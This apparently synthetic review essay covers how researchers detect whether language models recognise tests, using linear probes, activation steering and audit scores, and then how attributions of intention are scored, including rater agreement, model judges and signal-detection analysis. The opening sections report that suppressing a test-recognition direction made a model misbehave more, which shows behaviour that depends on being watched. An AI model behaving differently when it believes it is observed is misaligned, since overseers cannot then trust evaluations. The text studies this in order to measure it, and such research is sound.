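Sometimes the record is too incomplete to show whether a model suspects a test. Souly and colleagues found no mention of testing from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning, and the model writes little while using tools. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out reasoning before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time. Such a model can express suspicion only in its answer, where a user who asked for working code has no use for it.

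Heidari and colleagues looked for unstated recognition inside six open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair began with words like "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the two prompts in a pair, the average difference is

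v = (1/16) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻).

The vector v defines a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt with activations a, the researchers computed s = a · v / |v|, which measures how far the activations lie in that direction. A high score means the activations resemble those for a real user. Researchers call this a linear probe.

In every model, the probe's score at the best layer separated real users' prompts from the questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7. The models then answered 1,000 questions from that test three times each. A model judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of any model's outputs, and explicit statements of it in no more than 0.2%. The judge had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it may have slightly undercounted evaluation awareness. Even so, the models almost never mentioned a distinction that the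 probe could detect in their activations.

But the probe did not predict well which outputs would mention a test. Its correlation with the judge's scores was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was weaker than one obtained with random directions. Low correlations were partly to be expected because such remarks were rare. If a fraction p of outputs contain any sign of awareness, even a probe that ranked them all above the rest would reach a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, where p was 0.053, this limit is 0.39. The probe's correlation was 0.188, about half the limit, while a random direction reached 0.134. The probe may have picked up a little of what leads to a remark, but the evidence for this is weak.

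The AUROC result has weaknesses too. The two sets of prompts differ in subject and style as well as in purpose, so a probe could separate them without detecting whether the model represents them as tests. Choosing the best layer afterwards also inflates the result, since at some layers the probe did worse than chance. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* shows that such probes are sensitive to wording: rewriting prompts to sound more like real use, while keeping their meaning, raised a probe's realism scores by 30% on average. The probe may still measure more than style, because a model could reasonably infer a prompt's purpose partly from its wording.

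Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations and watching what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues pushed four models' activations towards the "AI evaluator" side, which raised the average judge score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes about tests. But pushing a model towards "evaluator" may work much like a leading question, by supplying the idea inside the model instead of in the prompt, and the result doesn't show that the idea was active beforehand.

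Suppressing a representation avoids this problem. According to an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, when the company weakened one internal direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often. Random directions had much smaller effects. This suggests that the representation had been influencing the model's behavior as well as its remarks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* likewise reports that changing such activations in open reasoning models affected how safely they behaved, though the effect differed between models.

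Anthropic has since used internal evidence in its routine audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

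Mythos 5.2 may have represented a test in more than 43% of transcripts, since a score between 2 and 5 can mean that the idea was present but had no effect. cheema complains that the card leaves the overall prevalence unclear and hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The ratings also depend on how well the investigator and the judge interpret the activations, and their interpretations are harder to check than a sentence in a transcript.

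The same approach could test whether a model attributes intentions to objects without saying so. A researcher could build a probe from pairs such as "the boat wanted to leave" and "the boat drifted away", then apply it while a model reads a record of a boat that was at its post at six and downstream at seven. Because the probe might respond only to the word "wanted", the researcher would first have to check it on sentences that attribute a wish in other words, such as "the boat had had enough of the harbour", and on sentences like "the deck wanted painting", where "wanted" attributes no wish.

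## How free responses are scored and compared with answers to questions

Scorers of free descriptions need a rule for separating remarks like "the boat wanted to leave", which attribute an intention, from remarks like "the deck wanted painting", which only mean that something needed doing. The rule must be clear enough that a second scorer would reach the same results.

### A scoring procedure

A scorer can first mark any wording that presents something as an agent, then discard conventional attributions, much as Mead did in Manus. Next, she checks whether the question, the instructions or an earlier part of the conversation supplied the idea. Finally, she looks for an elaboration or prediction that the respondent would have no reason to offer if the wording were only a manner of speaking.

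| | "The program wants a password" | "The sun smiled" | "The triangle is pretending to leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentive wording | "wants" | "smiled" | "pretending" |
| Conventional? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Input that would supply the idea | An error message in the same words | A request for a nursery rhyme | An instruction to imagine people |
| Elaboration that would count | "It's trying to catch me out, so it will ask again when I'm tired" | "It wanted to cheer up the fishermen" | "It will turn back once the other one relaxes" |

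People say that a program "wants" a password when they mean only that it requires one, so the scorer discards the phrase unless the respondent adds something that suggests an actual wish. Adding "It will lock me out after three wrong guesses" is not enough, because a user who knows that programmers built in this rule can predict the lockout without attributing a wish to the program.

The smiling sun is familiar from songs and picture books, so a respondent who describes one may be repeating a stock image. Even an original description of a smiling sun would be animism but not an intentional attribution, because a smile isn't a goal, wish, belief or intention. To make an intentional attribution, the respondent has to add what the sun wanted or thought.

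"The triangle is pretending to leave" counts as an intentional attribution because pretending means trying to make somebody believe something false, and the sentence is not a stock phrase. It also implies that the triangle will come back, which "the triangle moves towards the gap" does not. Whether the attribution is unprompted depends on the instructions. In *Computer applications in clinical psychology*, for example, the researchers had asked viewers to imagine that the triangles could be people.

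Earlier text can give a model an idea as easily as an instruction can. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* includes a story in which a girl warns a sandwich of an attack and the sandwich wails that its family is in danger. A model that then calls the sandwich worried is only following the story, which already gives the sandwich feelings.

Requiring elaboration penalises short answers, since a single sentence leaves little room for it. After the description, the researcher can ask "What will happen next?", which prompts a prediction without mentioning a goal. She should also report her counts before and after discarding conventional phrases, to show how much the result depends on that judgement.

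Published scales are usually simpler. *Humorous peer play and social understanding in childhood* describes a study in which children watched five clips of moving triangles and answered "What happened in the cartoon?" A description scored 1 if it mentioned only an action, 2 if it mentioned an interaction, and 3 if it contained an explicit mental-state term such as "think", "know", "want" or "feel". This rule is easy to apply, but it gives full marks to "the triangle wants to get out" even if the child also says that a stuck drawer doesn't want to open, and so may be using "want" without attributing an intention.

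Programs that count words from a fixed list are even cruder. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* that such programs can miss relevant words and can't use context to work out what a word means. For example, a program that looked for "want" would treat the boat and the deck alike.

### Agreement between raters

Two people can apply the same rule differently, so researchers usually have a second rater score some of the responses. The percentage on which the raters agree can be misleading when attributions are rare, because both raters will mark most descriptions as containing none. Kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula

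κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

If two raters each mark five of 100 descriptions as containing an attribution, but never the same ones, they still agree on the 90 that neither marked, so Pₒ is 0.90. Raters who marked 5% at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 of the descriptions, so kappa is about −0.05. If the two raters had agreed on three of their five, raw agreement would rise only from 90% to 96%, but kappa would rise to 0.58.

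In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people scored GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions. They agreed on 70% of the answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.00. This can happen if, for example, one rater marks every answer correct and the other marks 70% correct, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 70%.

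Trained raters can agree much more closely. In the children's triangle study, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for the five clips. For scores on a longer scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give each response nearly the same score. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports values above 0.84 for descriptions of the triangles by autistic and non-autistic people. The raters didn't know which group each person belonged to. Scorers of AI output also shouldn't know which model wrote a description, or whether the researcher expected it to contain an attribution.

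High agreement shows only that raters apply a rule consistently. If the manual wrongly tells two raters to count every "chases" as an intention, they can still agree perfectly. Even trained researchers may also gradually start to apply a scoring guide differently, according to *What is on your mind?* (2020), which tested programs for scoring children's answers about other people's minds.

### Language models as judges

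A study with thousands of responses may rely on a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Lyu and colleagues tested whether models could score people's explanations of unpleasant incidents, such as a group of teenagers laughing as the respondent walks past. Respondents explain why the others acted that way, and raters score how much hostile intent each explanation attributes to those others. Two human raters had reached an intraclass correlation of 0.80 on these scores.

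Lyu and colleagues trained two models on half of the human ratings and tested them on the rest. The models' scores matched the human ratings better after this training, and reproduced known differences between people with and without brain injuries. This is encouraging because the task closely resembles scoring intentional attributions. But respondents to the questionnaire are asked directly for a reason, and their answers are about people. A model that scores "they were mocking me" accurately may have trouble with "the sun smiled", where the main difficulty is recognising a conventional expression.

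The scoring programs in *What is on your mind?* were accurate overall but had problems with creative and unique answers, and with bad spelling. In a search for unprompted attributions, an unusual answer may be the most informative one, so a judge with good average accuracy can still get the most important answers wrong.

Other validation studies give mixed results. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), two experts checked a judge that measured how much of a social scene a model's description covered. The experts' figures were 4.8 percentage points higher than the judge's, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 10.7. The paper finds no significant bias, but the check used few responses, and the judge could be underestimating coverage by as much as 10 percentage points. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between a judge and the average of three human raters was 0.58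 for one task and below 0.2 for two others.

Researchers also cannot rely on a second model judge to confirm the first. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that the scores of two small model judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.28 and 0.34 with people's scores. Both judges gave higher scores than people did, so averaging their scores would not have removed the error.

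Measured agreement between a judge and human experts also depends on the form of the score. In *RECITE* (2026), where a judge assessed revisions of eligibility criteria, kappa between the judge and human experts was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4 but 0.29 for yes-or-no verdicts. Part of the gap arises because the version of kappa used for the longer scale gives credit for near misses. Still, a judge that must answer "attribution" or "no attribution" cannot mark a case such as the smiling sun as doubtful.

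#### The judges in the triangles study

A judge's instructions can bias a comparison, as they did in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. The first version of the judge prompt included an expected score for each clip, which the researchers had derived from the averages of Castelli's human participants. For a mental-state clip, the expected Intentionality score might be 4 to 5. The researchers then compared the judges' scores with the same human averages, which made the comparison partly circular.

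The judges then scored the same descriptions again without the human scores. The models' average Intentionality score on the mental-state clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31, which suggests that the human scores had raised the judges' ratings. The main finding still held, because the models had scored far below typically developing adults even with the higher ratings.

The judges still saw each clip's type and intended plot. They need the plot to score Appropriateness, but not Intentionality. Knowing that a clip is supposed to show coaxing may lead a judge to read more intention into a description like "the large triangle stays near the small one". Having separate judges score Intentionality without seeing the type or plot would remove this risk.

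Before the main study, the researchers tested the judges on 14 examples that Castelli and colleagues had published with human scores. All three judges came within half a point of every human score and gave identical scores in five repetitions. But published examples tend to be clear cases, and these may have been in the judges' training data. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked the judges against human scores on the nine models' own descriptions.

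They also checked whether judges favoured models from their own company. Leaving out the scores judges gave to those models did not change the median for any type of clip. However, this check would have missed a bias that moved the mean by 0.15, because removing the human averages from the prompt had moved it by that much without changing any of the medians.

People should score a random sample of the actual responses to check the judge. The sample should include descriptions in which the judge found no attribution, because missed attributions can only be found there.

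### A worked experiment on wording

Scored free descriptions and answers to leading questions can give very different rates of intention attribution. To find out why, a researcher needs to test both events that involve an agent and events that do not.

Suppose she writes 200 short records of boats that left their moorings. In the 100 agentive records, clues such as wet footprints and a missing oar point to a person acting on purpose. In the 100 non-agentive records, the clues point to a frayed rope and a strong current. A model receives each record in two separate requests, one asking "What happened?" and the other asking "What was the purpose behind this?" The scorer marks a reply as "agent" if it contains an intentional attribution.

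A hit is an "agent" reply to an agentive record, and a false alarm is an "agent" reply to a non-agentive one. These invented results show why both are necessary:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Leading wording | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |

If the researcher had used only agentive records, the leading question would have seemed to improve the model's performance from 80% to 95%. The false alarms show that the model also became much more likely to report a purpose where there was none.

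Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Sensitivity is how well the respondent distinguishes the two kinds of event, and the criterion is how much evidence the respondent needs before saying "agent". With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

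The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.1) is −1.282. For the neutral wording,

d′ = 0.842 + 1.282 ≈ 2.12 and c = −½(0.842 − 1.282) = 0.22.

For the leading wording, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.4) is −0.253, so

d′ = 1.645 + 0.253 ≈ 1.90 and c = −½(1.645 − 0.253) ≈ −0.70.

A positive criterion means the respondent is reluctant to say "agent", and a negative one means the respondent says it readily. The leading question mainly made the model readier to say "agent", lowering the criterion by 0.92 and sensitivity by only 0.22. With 100 records of each kind and independent replies, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.17 and 0.33, so the change in criterion is far too large to be chance, while the change in sensitivity could easily be chance.

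The formulas fail if a model has no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of records, so that 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

#### Expectations in people and models

People show a similar effect when an experimenter tells them what to expect. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, had 74 adults watch dots that sometimes moved like a person walking. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other group that 25% did, but the true figure was 50% for both. The group that expected more walkers was more ready to report one, especially when many extra dots obscured the display. The effect disappeared among the 26 participants who had guessed the purpose of the study. A model that recognises a test of suggestibility might correct for it in the same way.

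Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models to judge whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and gave them comparable information about base rates. Models trained only to predict text adjusted their answers too little, while most models further trained as assistants adjusted too much. Assistants may therefore be particularly sensitive to a remark like "most of these boats were stolen".

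Other instructions seem to have similar effects. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares 13 models under eight families of system prompt and reports that the prompts affect the criterion more than sensitivity. A confusing question could also lower sensitivity, so the researcher should calculate both.

#### Mirrored questions and other controls

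Asking both a yes-or-no question and its opposite can show how much of a model's apparent reluctance to see agents is only a tendency to answer "no". Dong and colleagues, studying when models think an action is justified, asked both "Is using the tool a wise choice?" and reversed versions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" Of the 16 models they tested this way, four seemed cautious almost entirely because they tended to answer "no", while the other twelve were still cautious after accounting for that tendency.

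For the boats, the mirrored questions could be "Did somebody mean this to happen?" and "Did this happen without anybody meaning it to?" A "no" to the mirrored question counts as "agent". If t is the model's threshold for judging that an agent was involved and b is its bias toward answering "no", the direct question gives a criterion of t + b and the mirrored one gives t − b. If the two results are 0.50 and −0.90, for example, the threshold is their average, −0.20, and the bias is half their difference, 0.70. The model therefore judges slightly too readily that an agent was involved, although its answers to the direct question suggested the opposite. This calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong for both questions.

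A low criterion may also be unrelated to agents. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* describes an experiment at a paranormal fair in which people classified blurred pictures as faces or houses. Earlier studies had suggested that believers in the paranormal tend to see agents that aren't there. When the alternative was a house, however, believers showed no such bias, and sceptics tended to mistake faces for houses. The earlier result may have reflected a general readiness to say "yes". In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) studied 723 people and found that paranormal belief was associated with both a greater readiness to report patterns and a lower sensitivity to real ones. The boat experiment should therefore also ask about something without intentions, such as a storm, to test whether a model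 invents thieves more readily than storms.

Each combination of record and wording needs a fresh context, because a model that has just given a purpose for one missing boat may be more likely to give one for the next. Even separate requests should be sent in random order. If all the neutral questions were sent on Monday and the leading ones on Friday, a change to the model during the week could be mistaken for an effect of wording. The judge should also receive the replies separately and in random order.

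With free descriptions, the criterion partly measures what a model mentions, since it may recognise an agent but leave it out. The scorer's mistakes also affect the result. If a judge finds every real attribution but also wrongly marks 5% of the descriptions that contain none, about half of a measured 10% false-alarm rate comes from the judge.

### What a count of zero can rule out

A researcher who finds no attributions at all can't conclude that the true rate is zero. If each of n independent cases has a probability p of containing an attribution, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time is the solution of

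(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper bound the rule of three.

For the 41 children in Mead's main group, the bound is about 7%. If 7% of children raised this way would draw a sun with a face, about one in twenty groups of 41 would include no such child.

Dividing 3 by Mead's 32,000 drawings would give a bound below 0.01%, but drawings by the same child aren't independent. With about 780 drawings per child and a correlation of r between drawings by the same child, the number of independent cases is roughly

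32,000 / (1 + 779r).

With r = 0.5, the collection is equivalent to only about 82 independent drawings, and the bound is 3.7%. With r = 1, it is equivalent to 41, and the bound is back to about 7%. Even these 41 children aren't fully independent, since they all grew up in Pere with one language, so the village is closer to a single case for a claim about children in general.

Two hundred fresh requests to one model for "the sun over a harbour" give independent evidence about how it responds to that phrase, but not about other phrases or models. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* grouped repeated answers by model and question when estimating uncertainty, so the repetitions did not make the results look more certain than they were.

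The bound also holds only if the scorer notices every attribution. If she notices only 80% of them, the bound for 41 children rises from about 7% to about 9%.

### Learned wording or a general tendency

Even when an attribution meets every scoring criterion, its source may be unclear. The model may have learned particular phrases about suns and ships, or it may tend to explain many kinds of things through intentions. Descriptions of an unfamiliar machine could help separate these explanations, much as the street lamp did for drawings of the sun.

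Studies of animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things in language, show that models do more than repeat fixed phrases. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* used stories about a granny who chats with either a confectioner or an apple pie. Seven models, including GPT-4, rated how surprising each story was from 0 to 30. At first they rated the talking pie as more surprising, but the difference shrank as the story went on and, in the largest models, disappeared by the fifth sentence. Brain recordings from people had shown the same adaptation, but earlier in the story.

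This suggests that the larger models can treat almost anything as an agent once a story does so. It doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, and a model's rating of its own surprise isn't equivalent to a brain response. Some other tests in the same study measure convention more than animacy. In one, models had to reject "The glove was noticed by some mouse", although a mouse is alive and can notice a glove.

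#### Before and after assistant training

Researchers can also compare a model trained only to predict text with the assistant that a developer made from it. If both describe boats as wanting things, the habit probably came from human writing, but if only the assistant does, its further training is the more likely cause. The researcher has to prompt both in the same format, since a model without assistant training may continue a question instead of answering it.

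Versions of a model before and after assistant training may differ more in what they say than in what they represent. Laubrock compared both versions of six models. In the task about human and AI texts, the models' activations contained information that distinguished the two kinds of text, but their answers made poor use of it, and assistant training lowered the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34. Training had the opposite effect when the models judged the truth of sentences containing "not", where it repaired poor answers. An assistant that never attributes wishes to boats may therefore still associate the two and have only stopped saying so.

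Besides disabling refusals, Kim and colleagues directly strengthened a direction in models' activations associated with claims to be conscious. The average rating of mind rose to 7.54 for animals and 6.99 for natural things such as the ocean. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the change made the models' answers to surveys about values and religion more like people's. But it also narrowed the gap between ratings of animals and technology to 0.72 points, from 2.16 in the models as released, while people rated animals 4.39 points higher. In terms of signal detection, this looks more like a lower criterion for attributing mind than a better ability to tell what has one.

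#### Personas and languages

A persona is a character that a model is instructed to play. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* proposes testing whether a human-like persona would lead models to attribute minds more as people do. If a model describes the sea as angry when it plays a sailor but not when it plays an engineer, it can imitate how each of them talks, but neither description clearly reflects the model's own tendency. A persona is also part of the input, so asking a model to play a poet may elicit the attribution just as a leading question does. Attributions that persist across several personas, including unimaginative ones, are better evidence of a general tendency.

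Comparing languages could help show whether grammar and idiom are a cause of the attributions. A researcher could give a model the same record in English and in a language whose speakers don't call ships "she". If the attributions appear only in English, they probably follow English usage. If they appear in both, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have carried an English habit into the other language.

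Freire and colleagues describe a study of human-robot interaction by Spatola and colleagues, who distinguished attributing thought to a robot from attributing emotion to it. Among East Asian participants, people with stronger animistic beliefs were more inclined to attribute thought but not emotion, while the reverse was true among Western participants. A single score for the tendency to see minds would have hidden this difference, so researchers who compare models across languages should also score thoughts and feelings separately.

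### Attributing minds and having experiences

Even if a model's descriptions passed every control and showed a general tendency to attribute minds to things, they would show how the model describes the world, not that it has experiences. A one-line program could print "The sun is happy" without feeling anything. Although a language model is far more complicated, the sentence alone is no better evidence of experience when a model writes it.

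Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, which includes planning and communicating, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. An observer can reasonably treat a chess program as having a plan without supposing that it feels pain when it loses. The same distinction applies to a system that makes attributions. It may need considerable skill at representing goals and beliefs to work out that the triangle is pretending to leave, but that skill is part of agency, not experience.

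People understand other minds partly from their own experience, but a language model that attributes feelings need not have any itself, because it can draw on the enormous amount that people have written about theirs. Kim and colleagues' results also give little sign that models draw on experience of their own. Models rated their own minds about the same as those of chatbots in general. As released, they gave themselves 2.17 and chatbots 2.41. After the researchers strengthened the direction associated with consciousness, they gave themselves 7.04 and chatbots 6.95. A model's rating of its own mind may therefore reflect only how it rates chatbots in general.

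*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* suggests that models are biased towards things like themselves, because they attributed too much mind to technology and too little to animals. It interprets this as a sign of some self-referential processing. The evidence for this bias in released models is weak, because in the paper's own results they attributed less mind to technology than people did, and the later study by Kim and colleagues found almost no difference.

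A lack of attributions is also not evidence that an AI system has no experiences. The children of Pere did not attribute wishes to canoes, and nobody doubts that the children had experiences.
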